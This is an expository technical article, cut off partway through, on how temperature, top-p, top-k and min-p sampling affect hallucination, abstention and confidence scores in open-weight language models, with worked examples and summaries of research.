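# How temperature, top-p and top-k affect hallucination and confidence signals in open-weight language models

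## What decoding settings do, and what counts as hallucination and confidence

A large language model continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure, the decoder, picks one. The main settings that control this choice are temperature, top-p and top-k. They are not part of the model, so a user can change them without retraining it, and the same model can then write different text from the same prompt.

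Hallucinations are fluent statements by a language model that are false or that its sources do not support. The usual advice for factual work is to lower the temperature, but Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, found that guides giving this advice rarely cite evidence for it. Decoding settings can also affect the confidence scores that developers use to tell doubtful answers from sound ones. Many of these scores are calculated from token probabilities or from several sampled answers to the same question, so changing the settings can change the score as well as the answer.

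### From scores to a chosen token

The last layer of the model produces a raw score, a logit, for each token. A function named the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Temperature enters as a number $T$ that divides every logit first:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. At $T=1$ the formula returns the model's own distribution.

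Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The answer is Canberra, but many people would guess Sydney. In this invented example, the logits are 2.30 for Sydney, 1.95 for Canberra, 0.69 for Melbourne and 0 for one other token (a real vocabulary has many thousands, and a city's name may take more than one). The exponentials are about 10, 7, 2 and 1, which add up to 20, so the probabilities are 0.50, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. The model's most probable answer is wrong, and the right answer is a fairly close second.

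At $T=0.5$, dividing by $T$ doubles every logit, which squares the exponentials to 100, 49, 4 and 1. Sydney's probability rises to about 0.65 and Canberra's falls to 0.32. At $T=2$, the exponentials become their square roots, which flattens the distribution to about 0.38 for Sydney, 0.32 for Canberra, 0.17 for Melbourne and 0.12 for the last token. Canberra loses a little probability in both cases, to Sydney at $T=0.5$ and to the unlikely answers at $T=2$.

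As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the token with the largest logit. This limit is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so it outputs Sydney every time. Software generally treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding because dividing the logits by zero is undefined.

Top-k, top-p and min-p are rules for truncation. Each keeps a set $S$ of tokens, gives every other token a probability of zero, and rescales the survivors so that they sum to one:

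$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} \quad \text{for } i \in S$$

They differ only in how they choose $S$:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens for which $\sum_{j \in S} p_j \ge p$.
- Min-p keeps every token with $p_i \ge m \cdot p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the largest probability at that step and $m$ is a fraction the user sets.

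Top-p at 0.8 keeps Sydney and Canberra, because Sydney's probability alone (0.50) is below the threshold and their combined probability (0.85) is above it. Renormalizing raises their probabilities to 0.59 and 0.41. Top-k with $k=2$ gives the same result here. Min-p with $m=0.15$ removes tokens with a probability below $0.15 \times 0.50 = 0.075$, which in this case is only the last one.

| Setting | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Other |
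|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T=0.5 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| T=1, no truncation | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| T=2 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Top-p 0.8, or top-k 2 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p 0.15, or top-k 3 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0 |
| T=2, then top-p 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.8, then T=2 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding keeps some rows from adding up to exactly one. The truncation rows without a temperature use $T=1$.

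The last two rows contain the same settings in a different order. If temperature comes first, the flattened probabilities of Sydney and Canberra sum to only 0.71, so top-p also keeps Melbourne, which will make up a fifth of the answers. If truncation comes first, it removes Melbourne before temperature can raise its probability. La Rosa (2026) points out in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that the order matters for top-p and min-p, because both depend on probabilities that temperature changes, but not for top-k, because temperature doesn't change the tokens' ranking. The popular program llama.cpp truncates first by default, while La Rosa's main experiments applied temperature first, so "temperature 2, top-p 0.8" doesn't fully describe a decoder unless the order is also given.

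An answer takes many such steps. After picking each token, the decoder appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. If the decoder happens to sample a bad token early on, all the later tokens are conditioned on it.

### Where top-k and top-p came from

Top-k and top-p came out of work on two opposite failures in open-ended writing, not out of efforts to make models more truthful.

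Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, trained models to write short stories from a prompt. The standard decoder at the time was beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and looks for the most probable complete one. It produced short, generic sentences and phrases repeated from the training set. Sampling from the full distribution sometimes drew a very unlikely word, and the model then had to continue from a kind of mistake that was absent from its training. As a compromise, they drew each word at random from the 10 most likely candidates, which is top-k sampling with $k=10$.

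A fixed $k$ doesn't adjust to the number of reasonable next words. Hundreds could follow "She opened the door and saw a", so a small $k$ makes the text bland. When perhaps only one word is reasonable, as after "The capital of France is", a large $k$ lets in unsuitable tokens, and rescaling then increases their probability. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* so that the number of candidates would vary with the shape of the distribution. They blamed the incoherence of plain sampling on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together have far too much.

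Holtzman and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters, by generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding produced repetitive passages 73.66% of the time, top-p at 0.95 did so 0.36% of the time, and plain sampling 0.22%, compared with 0.28% for human text. But plain sampling produced text that was too erratic. Its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability, was 22.73, compared with 13.13 for top-p and 12.38 for human text. They also found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable, so a decoder that always picks the most probable token keeps repeating the phrase.

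Top-p's lead over top-k was smaller than its later popularity might suggest. Top-k with $k=640$ had a perplexity of 13.82 and a repetition rate of 0.28%, and it scored 0.94 on a measure combining human judgments and statistics, against 0.97 for top-p. The combination then in common use, $k=40$ with a temperature of 0.7, did badly, looping in 8.86% of passages. None of these metrics measures factual accuracy, so a passage could match human text on perplexity and repetition even if every fact in it were wrong.

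Finlayson, Koller and colleagues later proved, in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every token the decoder draws has a nonzero true probability, meaning that it could occur in the language the model imitates. This does not guarantee factual accuracy. People do write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so "Sydney" is a possible next word after "The capital of Australia is", even though the resulting sentence is false.

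Min-p is a more recent method that addresses a weakness in top-p. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, give the example of a sentence explaining that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At $T=1$, their model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At $T=3$, that falls to 34.4%, and top-p admits "water" and "moisture" because it adds tokens until their combined probability reaches a set threshold. Min-p scales its cutoff to the probability of the most likely token and keeps only "light" and "sunlight". Researchers disagree about whether this makes answers more accurate at ordinary temperatures.

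### What counts as a hallucination

In the broad sense, a hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the supplied source. A statement can meet either condition without meeting the other.

Checking an answer against facts about the world is the simpler of the two tests. A user asks a question, such as what the capital of Australia is, without attaching a document. The model answers from what it learned in training, and a grader compares the answer with a reference and marks "Sydney" wrong.

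An answer passes the test against a document if it follows from the text in the prompt. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) illustrates how this differs from factual accuracy with a document stating that Google was founded in 2001. A model that answers 1998 is right about Google but unfaithful to the document. This kind of mismatch is still an error for someone who wants a summary of a contract or a patient's file, because they want to know what the document says.

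Questions about missing information give the cleanest version of this test. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) used templates to generate documents from a database of invented facts, then included some questions about entities that appear in none of the documents. Any specific answer to such a question is a fabrication, so no human or machine judge has to interpret it. The fabrication rate is the share of these unanswerable questions that get a specific answer.

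Researchers classify hallucinations differently, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2023) uses "factuality hallucination" for errors about the world and "faithfulness hallucination" for departures from the user's input. Other researchers divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which conflict with the supplied text, and extrinsic ones. In the older usage that Huang and colleagues describe, extrinsic hallucinations are claims that nobody can verify from the source or from an external knowledge base. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) redefines extrinsic hallucinations as claims inconsistent with the model's training data.

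Bang and colleagues accept that, under this definition, a false answer is not a hallucination if it agrees with everything the model had access to. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 may say that the most recent Summer Olympics were held in Tokyo in 2021, which has been false since the Paris games of 2024. They sensibly separate outdated answers from invented ones, because a developer fixes the first by supplying newer information and the second by teaching the model to abstain. But the definition is hard to apply, because the supporting passage could be anywhere in an enormous training set. Bang and colleagues therefore approximate it by asking about Wikipedia articles that the training data very probably included and about things that do not exist, such as a made-up bookshop in Hong Kong.

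Abstentions also make the hallucination rate differ from the error rate. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never hallucinates but scores zero for accuracy. A setting that makes a model decline more often can therefore improve its hallucination rate while lowering its accuracy.

Some output makes no claim at all, such as a sentence repeated until the model reaches the length limit, or incoherent text. Renze and Guven's definition of hallucination covers responses that are "factually incorrect or nonsensical", so it includes both gibberish and plausible falsehoods. Grading software often groups the two unintentionally. La Rosa describes how this happens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. If the final-answer sentence is missing, the grader uses the last number in the text. Incoherent text usually contains a number somewhere, so the grader records a wrong answer.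 On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the same gibberish usually contains no option letter, but it is still scored as incorrect. Roig separately counts the responses that reached the length limit.

The distinction matters for temperature because very low settings encourage loops and very high ones encourage incoherent text. If readers see only that accuracy fell at $T=1.5$, they can't tell whether the model began to assert falsehoods or stopped producing sentences. These failures need different remedies, and false answers are more dangerous because a user spots gibberish at once but may well believe "Sydney".

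### Three families of confidence signal

A confidence signal is any number used to predict whether an answer is right. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 of them. Some are computed from the model's internal activations, but most belong to one of three families.

The first family uses token probabilities. The simplest method multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, which gives 0.50 for the one-token answer "Sydney". This product shrinks as answers get longer, even when each token is likely. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, so some methods average over tokens instead. Others use the full distribution at each step, not just the probability of the chosen token.

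Agreement among samples is the basis of another family. The user asks the same question perhaps ten times at a temperature above zero and checks how far the answers coincide. Since "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are different strings with one meaning, a method named semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning and then computes

$$H = -\sum_c p(c) \ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of probability in meaning group $c$. Zero means that every sample agrees. If each of the four tokens in the Australian example counts as its own meaning, $H$ is 1.09 at $T=1$.

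The remaining type of confidence signal comes from asking the model to assess its own answer. A follow-up prompt can ask for the model's confidence as a percentage, or it can ask whether the answer is correct, in which case the signal is the probability the model assigns to the token for "true".

Decoding settings affect these families differently. Agreement depends directly on the settings. In the example, $H$ falls to 0.77 at $T=0.5$ and rises to 1.29 at $T=2$. Under greedy decoding, all ten samples are Sydney and $H$ is zero, although the model's knowledge of Australia is the same throughout. The effect on token probabilities depends on whether the software logs them before or after temperature scaling. At $T=0.5$, the logged probability of Sydney is 0.50 before scaling and 0.65 after. The settings affect a self-assessment indirectly, through the answer being assessed and the sampling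 of the model's reply.

### Calibration and ranking

A useful confidence signal should have two properties, and they are separate.

Calibration means that the numbers can be taken at face value: of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts $N$ answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

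$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

For example, a model might give 100 answers, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.5. If 45 of the 60 are right, their accuracy is 0.75, a gap of 0.15 from their confidence. If 20 of the 40 are right, their accuracy equals their confidence and the gap is zero. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an ECE of $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$. The result depends somewhat on how the evaluator groups the answers.

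Ranking means that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of the exact values. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, if two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has higher confidence in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7. That is three of four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

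A confidence signal can be well calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones, and it can rank them well without being calibrated. If a model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the scores can't help find the mistakes. If the same model gives every right answer 0.95 and every wrong one 0.90, its AUROC is 1, and a cut-off at 0.92 would catch every error. But its average confidence is 0.93 and its accuracy is 0.60, so with all the answers in one group the ECE is 0.33. Ranking is needed to send the worst tenth of answers to a human checker, while calibration is needed to show users a confidence percentage.

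### Why open weights matter here

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The user picks the sampler, the order of its steps and the temperature, and can read the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position.

With open weights, researchers can compute token probabilities for text that a model generated earlier. Agnimo and colleagues wanted these probabilities for answers that human annotators had already checked for hallucinations, but the dataset contained only the text. Newly generated answers would not have matched the annotations, so the team ran the original open-weight models over the stored answers and recorded each token's probability.

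Several leading commercial models no longer let outside researchers run temperature sweeps. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if temperature, top-p or top-k is set to anything but the default. For Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page requires temperature to be 1.0 or unset and top-p to be at least 0.99, and does not allow top-k. Microsoft's documentation from mid-2025 listed temperature, top-p and log probabilities as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models. The limit on log probabilities has not been uniform. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer posted an error message that log probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, but still got some from GPT-5.1. On models with these restrictions, researchers can only measure agreement between repeated answers at the one permitted setting or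 ask the model how sure it is.

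## What the mathematics of sampling implies for error rates

Some effects of decoding settings on errors follow from the formulas alone. In the Australian example, Canberra lost probability both when the temperature rose to 2 and when it fell to 0.5. A simple rule about how each token's probability responds to temperature explains this, and also explains why lowering the temperature corrects a model's answers to some questions but makes it get others wrong every time.

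### How a token's probability responds to temperature

The algebra is easier with the inverse temperature $b = 1/T$, so that cooling means raising $b$. If $p_i$ is the model's own probability for token $i$ (at $T=1$), then its probability at other temperatures is

$$p_i(b) = \frac{p_i^{\,b}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,b}}$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log p_i(b) = b \log p_i - \log \sum_j p_j^{\,b}$. Differentiating with respect to $b$ then gives

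$$\frac{d}{db} \log p_i(b) = \log p_i - \sum_j p_j(b) \log p_j$$

The sum on the right is an average of the model's log-probabilities, weighted by the probabilities at the current temperature. Lowering the temperature makes a token more likely if its log-probability is above this average, and less likely if it is below.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the probability-weighted average logit rises with the inverse temperature $b = 1/T$ at a rate equal to the variance of the logits, which is never negative. The average climbs toward the top token's logit, so it eventually passes the logit of every less probable token, and from then on that token only loses probability. Cooling therefore keeps raising the right answer's probability all the way to $T=0$ only if that answer is already the most probable one.

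At $T=1$, Canberra's log-probability is $\log 0.35 = -1.05$, just above the average of $-1.09$, so lowering the temperature slightly still raises its probability, with most of the gain coming from Melbourne. Its probability peaks at 0.351 near $T=0.9$, then falls to 0.32 at $T=0.5$, 0.19 at $T=0.25$ and 0.03 at $T=0.1$, and greedy decoding never outputs Canberra.

Because $b = 1/T$, lowering the temperature by a fixed amount raises $b$ more when $T$ is already low. Going from $T=1$ to 0.9 raises $b$ from 1 to 1.11, but going from 0.3 to 0.2 raises it from 3.3 to 5. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) derives the same rule in terms of $T$, where this effect appears as a factor of $1/T^2$.

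Temperature does not change the ranking of tokens, so a multiple-choice benchmark scored on the most probable option letter gives the same accuracy at every temperature. Temperature can affect accuracy only when the decoder samples tokens at random.

### From one question to a hundred

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with one token each. On 60 of them, the right answer is the most likely token, with probability 0.7. On the other 40, a wrong answer is the most likely token, with probability 0.6, and the right answer has probability 0.2. Sampling at $T=1$ gets $60 \times 0.7 + 40 \times 0.2 = 50$ questions right on average. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it gets 60 right.

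Greedy decoding scores higher here because it gains 0.3 on each of the 60 easy questions (18 in total) and loses 0.2 on each of the 40 hard ones (8 in total). With 40 easy questions and 60 hard ones, the gain and the loss are both 12, and both decoders score 40. With fewer than 40 easy questions, greedy decoding does worse. Lowering the temperature for factual work therefore helps only if the model's first choice is right often enough.

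Temperature also changes which questions the model gets wrong. At $T=1$, about 18 of the 50 errors fall on easy questions and 32 on hard ones, and the questions affected differ from run to run. Greedy decoding makes the same 40 errors every time. If someone asks each question ten times at $T=1$, the leading answer will appear about seven times for an easy question and six times for a hard one, which is a weak signal. Under greedy decoding it appears all ten times for both, so the signal disappears. Probabilities logged after temperature scaling also lose this signal at low temperature, because the leading token's probability approaches 1 whether or not the token is right.

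Sampling can beat greedy decoding under a different scoring rule. Programmers often have a model try several times and then run tests to find an attempt that works, so coding benchmarks use pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds. With ten attempts, sampling at $T=1$ would solve about 96 of the 100 questions above, while greedy decoding would still solve 60.

Jeong (2026) points out in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* that the best temperature for any single question doesn't depend on $k$, the number of attempts. This is because pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, always rises with the chance that one attempt succeeds. The best temperature for a whole benchmark can still change with $k$, because a higher temperature helps some questions and hurts others. In one benchmark Jeong invented, half easy and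 half hard, the best temperature is 0 for one or two attempts, 0.32 for three and 0.67 for ten. In another, it falls as the number of attempts grows. These results assume independent attempts and a perfect test of whether an attempt succeeded. Someone asking a factual question usually has no such test, so a temperature tuned for pass@k on code is a poor guide to how often a single answer will be false.

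### Abstention can move either way

Under the sampling formulas, whether a low temperature makes a model more cautious depends on how the model divides its probability among the invented answers.

Suppose a user asks for the signing date of a contract that doesn't give one, and the model assigns "not stated" a probability of 0.4. The other 0.6 is split among invented dates. If there are six of these with a probability of 0.1 each, "not stated" is the most probable answer, so greedy decoding always returns it. But if one invented date has a probability of 0.5 and another has 0.1, greedy decoding always returns the more probable invented date.

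| Temperature | Fabrication rate, six dates at 0.1 | Fabrication rate, dates at 0.5 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 62% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 71% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

At $T=1$ the two models produce invented dates at the same rate, because sampling reproduces the total probability of those dates. Greedy decoding depends only on the largest single probability. Truncation can also make the models' error rates differ. Min-p at 0.3 removes all six invented dates for the first model but keeps the leading one for the second, where it then makes up 56% of the answers.

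A fabrication rate at one temperature is therefore weak evidence of the rate at another, and finding out which pattern is more common in real models requires measuring their fabrication rates. In the example, a model that has no idea of the date will probably spread its guesses across many dates, and lowering the temperature should help. If the document contains some other date, such as the day the contract takes effect, the model has one obvious wrong candidate, and lowering the temperature may make it fabricate every time.

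### Long answers and the unlikely tail

Errors in long answers have another source. Suppose each token carries a small probability $\varepsilon$ of a draw so bad that the rest of the text goes wrong. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one in an answer of $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If each token independently has an error probability of $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, the probability of at least one error rises from 0.1% in a one-token answer to 26% in an answer of 300 tokens and 95% in one of 3,000. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01% lowers the last two figures to 3% and 26%.

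*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) traces unsuitable words in sampled text to the way models are trained. The training penalty grows without limit as the probability a model gives to the actual next word approaches zero, so the model learns to give every word at least a little probability. The paper treats the model's output as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform one. In its demonstration, a simple model predicts each word from the previous four, with a uniform distribution mixed in. Once a word was drawn from the uniform part, the context matched nothing in the training data, and a passage about a metabolic disorder turned into a string of unrelated words.

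Temperature strongly affects the total probability of this tail because the tail contains so many tokens. If the best token has a probability of 99.9% at $T=1$ and 50,000 others share the remaining 0.1% equally, the tail's share is about 0.001% at $T=0.8$, 1.9% at $T=1.2$ and 27% at $T=1.5$. A 1.9% chance per token would make at least one bad draw in 300 tokens almost certain. Real tails are less even, but the example shows why output can collapse over a fairly narrow range of temperatures. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) proves an upper bound on the quality of text of a given length. As the temperature rises, the bound falls toward the share of all possible token strings that would be acceptable, which is the quality that choosing tokens uniformly at random would achieve.

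This is the case for truncation, especially when the decoder applies it before temperature. But truncation also removes some good tokens. Hewitt and colleagues point out that when a text begins with "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 removes every other continuation, including the names of other Donalds. Finlayson and colleagues accept that any probability threshold will discard some valid tokens.

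Truncation helps much less when the model's most probable answer is wrong. Rescaling doesn't change the odds between the remaining tokens, so Canberra and Sydney stay at 7 to 10 however much of the tail is removed. Removing every token except these two raises Canberra's probability from 0.35 to 0.41, which is the most truncation can achieve, because removing one more token would remove Canberra.

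### Cooling each token and cooling the whole answer

So far, each answer has been a single choice. When an answer has several tokens, the decoder applies the temperature to one token at a time, so a low temperature does not necessarily favor the answers to which the model assigns the highest overall probability.

Suppose someone asks who wrote *Middlemarch*, each first name and surname is one token, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.40 to George Eliot (the right answer), 0.35 to Charles Dickens and 0.25 to Charles Kingsley. Eliot is the most probable answer. But "Charles" has a probability of 0.60 as the first token, so greedy decoding starts with "Charles" and continues with "Dickens".

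| Method | George Eliot | Charles Dickens | Charles Kingsley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own distribution | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Each token at T=0.5 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Whole answers at T=0.5 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole answers as T approaches 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the temperature formula treats each complete answer as a single item. Lowering the temperature this way raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.40 to 0.46, while lowering it token by token reduces that probability to 0.31.

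*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses a similar two-token example and proves that ordinary temperature and cooling whole answers differ in general. Ordinary temperature adds up the probabilities of all answers that begin with a token, then raises the total to the power $b$. Cooling whole answers raises each answer's probability to the power $b$ first, then adds the results.

A paper from October 2026 isolates exactly what ordinary temperature leaves out. Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, write the probability of the next token $w$ after a text $h$, under whole-answer cooling, in a form equivalent to

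$$q(w \mid h) \propto p(w \mid h)^b \, \Psi(hw), \qquad \Psi(hw) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid hw)^b$$

where $c$ runs over every possible continuation. Ordinary temperature keeps the first factor and drops $\Psi$. At $b=2$ in the example, $\Psi$ is 1 for "George", which has only one continuation, and $0.583^2 + 0.417^2 = 0.51$ for "Charles", which has two. The correction cuts the weight of "Charles" from 0.36 to 0.185, while "George" stays at 0.16.

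The two methods agree if $\Psi$ is the same for every candidate token, and they always agree on the last token because nothing follows it. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves that the gap between them depends entirely on how spread out the continuations are. The gap can be arbitrarily large even for two-token answers, according to *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026).

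Users nearly always get the token-by-token version because the other takes too much computation. Calculating $\Psi$ exactly requires a sum over a number of continuations that grows exponentially with length. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) notes that even finding the single most probable text is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known.

Finding the most probable output wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In machine translation, earlier researchers found that this output was often an empty string. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) reports that sampling rarely produces one. In 1,000 samples per sentence, empty translations appeared for between 7.2% and 29.1% of sentences in the held-out data, and only about once for each of those sentences. An empty string can still be the most probable output because the probability of any long translation is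 a product of many factors below one, and because the remaining probability is spread across so many good translations.

Cooling whole answers can also favor a wrong answer when the model has several ways to reach the right one. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, tested this on reasoning problems, which the model works through in writing before it answers. They drew eight solutions per problem and took the most common answer. Sharpening the distribution over whole solutions with $b=4$ lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 18.5 percentage points. In the setting they examined closely, sharpening raised the total probability of correct solutions, but it raised the probability of the strongest wrong answer even more. The right answers here play the same role as the invented dates in the abstention example.

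Lowering the temperature at each token always reduces the entropy of a single choice, making repeated samples of it more alike, but it can increase the entropy of a longer text. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model whose first token has two options, with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. The likelier option leads to another nearly even choice, and the other leads to an almost certain second token. Cooling favors the branch with the more uncertain second token, so the entropy of the whole text rises from about 1.05 at $T=0.5$ to 1.08 at $T=0.1$ before falling. The effect is small and they did not test it on real language models, but it shows that there is no general guarantee that cooler samples agree more, which matters for confidence signals based on agreement.

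### Assumptions that real models break

The derivative rule is exact for one token in a fixed context, but most answers don't fit that description. A model might write "Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" or a paragraph of reasoning that ends in a city, and each opening changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. The 100-question example also assumes that greedy decoding gives identical output in every run, which is true only if the hardware and software reproduce the same logits.

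The compounding formula assumes that every token carries the same independent risk of error and that the model never recovers from a mistake. In practice, the risk is concentrated at points where the model is uncertain, and models sometimes correct themselves after a bad token. Related errors also cluster, because a model that invents a date early in a biography is more likely to invent later dates that fit it. The 26% figure therefore illustrates scale and is not a forecast for a particular model.

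The assumption that matters most is that probable answers tend to be right. For cooling applied to whole answers, the derivative rule becomes

$$\frac{d}{db}\,\text{accuracy} = \text{Cov}(\text{correct}, \log p)$$

The covariance is taken over possible answers to the same question, so accuracy improves only if correct answers to that question tend to be more probable than wrong ones. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) derives this relation and tests how well it holds for open-weight Qwen and Olmo models, using eight decoding methods and six benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, coding and multiple-choice knowledge.

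Across different questions, more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct. But temperature only affects which answer is chosen for a given question, and among answers to the same question, the relationship was weak and inconsistent. Changing a method's settings almost always produced more probable text, yet accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Token probabilities can therefore help identify which answers to double-check, even when lowering the temperature doesn't improve accuracy.

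Papagiannis and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the theory by asking which decoder maximizes pass@k while keeping its output varied and plausible. In general, that decoder must weigh both a token's probability and how likely the finished text is to pass. Temperature alone, applied to whole answers, is the best choice if and only if correctness rises linearly with an answer's average log-probability per token. On two coding benchmarks, a decoder that estimated the chance of success had the best average score in 16 of 18 comparisons, while their temperature-only method did about as well as an ordinary tuned temperature. But they trained that estimate on programs that had passed or failed automatic tests, and most factual questions have no comparable test.

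## Experiments on questions answered from memory

When a model answers without a source text, a false answer can come from a gap in what it learned or from randomly sampling a wrong token. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving a model the same prompts at several decoding settings and changing nothing else. The published results seem to disagree. In some experiments, extra randomness raises the error rate by more than ten percentage points, while in others accuracy hardly changes between a temperature of 0 and 1.

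### Long continuations

One early experiment let models write freely. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, built a test named FactualityPrompts from 16,000 sentences, half of them true and half false. A model continues each sentence however it likes, and software compares the continuation with Wikipedia. The main metric is the named-entity error:

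$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{named entities that the Wikipedia article doesn't contain}}{\text{all named entities in the continuation}}$$

This is a crude measure of truth. A continuation can take all its names from the article and still get the relationship between them wrong, and a true remark about someone the article doesn't mention counts as an error. The metric correlated well with one researcher's manual fact-checks of 200 continuations (−0.77), but less well with a majority vote that included two crowd workers (−0.46).

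Lee and colleagues compared greedy decoding with top-p at 0.9 on five base models. These are the results for true prompts:

| Parameters | Error, top-p 0.9 | Error, greedy | Repetition, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7% | 48.6% | 59.1% |
| 357 million | 56.7% | 43.0% | 45.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 39.9% | 33.1% |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6% | 28.1% | 19.4% |
| 530 billion | 33.3% | 20.9% | 15.9% |

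Greedy decoding had lower error than top-p at every model size, but it also produced the repetitive loops that top-p was meant to prevent. The largest model's repetition rate was 15.9% under greedy decoding and 0.13% under top-p.

A loop could make greedy decoding look more truthful than it is, because a looping model stops introducing new names and so has fewer chances to get one wrong. Loops would also dilute the error if the software counted every mention. For example, a continuation that names one entity correctly and one wrongly has an error of 50%, but repeating the correct sentence nine more times would lower it to 1 in 11, or 9%. This dilution shouldn't happen, because Lee and colleagues define the metric over the set of entities, which should count each name once.

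The table suggests that repetition loops are not the main reason for greedy decoding's advantage over top-p. Greedy repetition fell from 59% in the smallest model to 16% in the largest, but the advantage shrank only from about 15 percentage points to 12. As a share of the errors made under top-p, the advantage grew from 24% to 37%.

The other metric is the share of continuations that a separate model judges to follow from sentences in Wikipedia. For the largest model, it rose from 11.8% under top-p to 31.9% under greedy decoding. Loops could inflate this number too, because a text that repeats one claim is easier to support than one that makes five different claims.

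### Varying the randomness within a text

Lee and colleagues suspected that random draws do more harm late in a sentence than early. Almost anything can follow a full stop. After "Samuel Witwer's father is a", only a few words make the sentence true, and their model wrote "Lutheran minister", which was false. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers top-p as each sentence goes on:

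1. The first token of a sentence uses the ordinary threshold $p$, such as 0.9.
2. Each later token multiplies the threshold by a decay factor $\lambda$.
3. The threshold never falls below a lower bound $\omega$.
4. After a full stop, the threshold returns to $p$.

For the $t$-th token of a sentence, the threshold is

$$p_t = \max(\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1})$$

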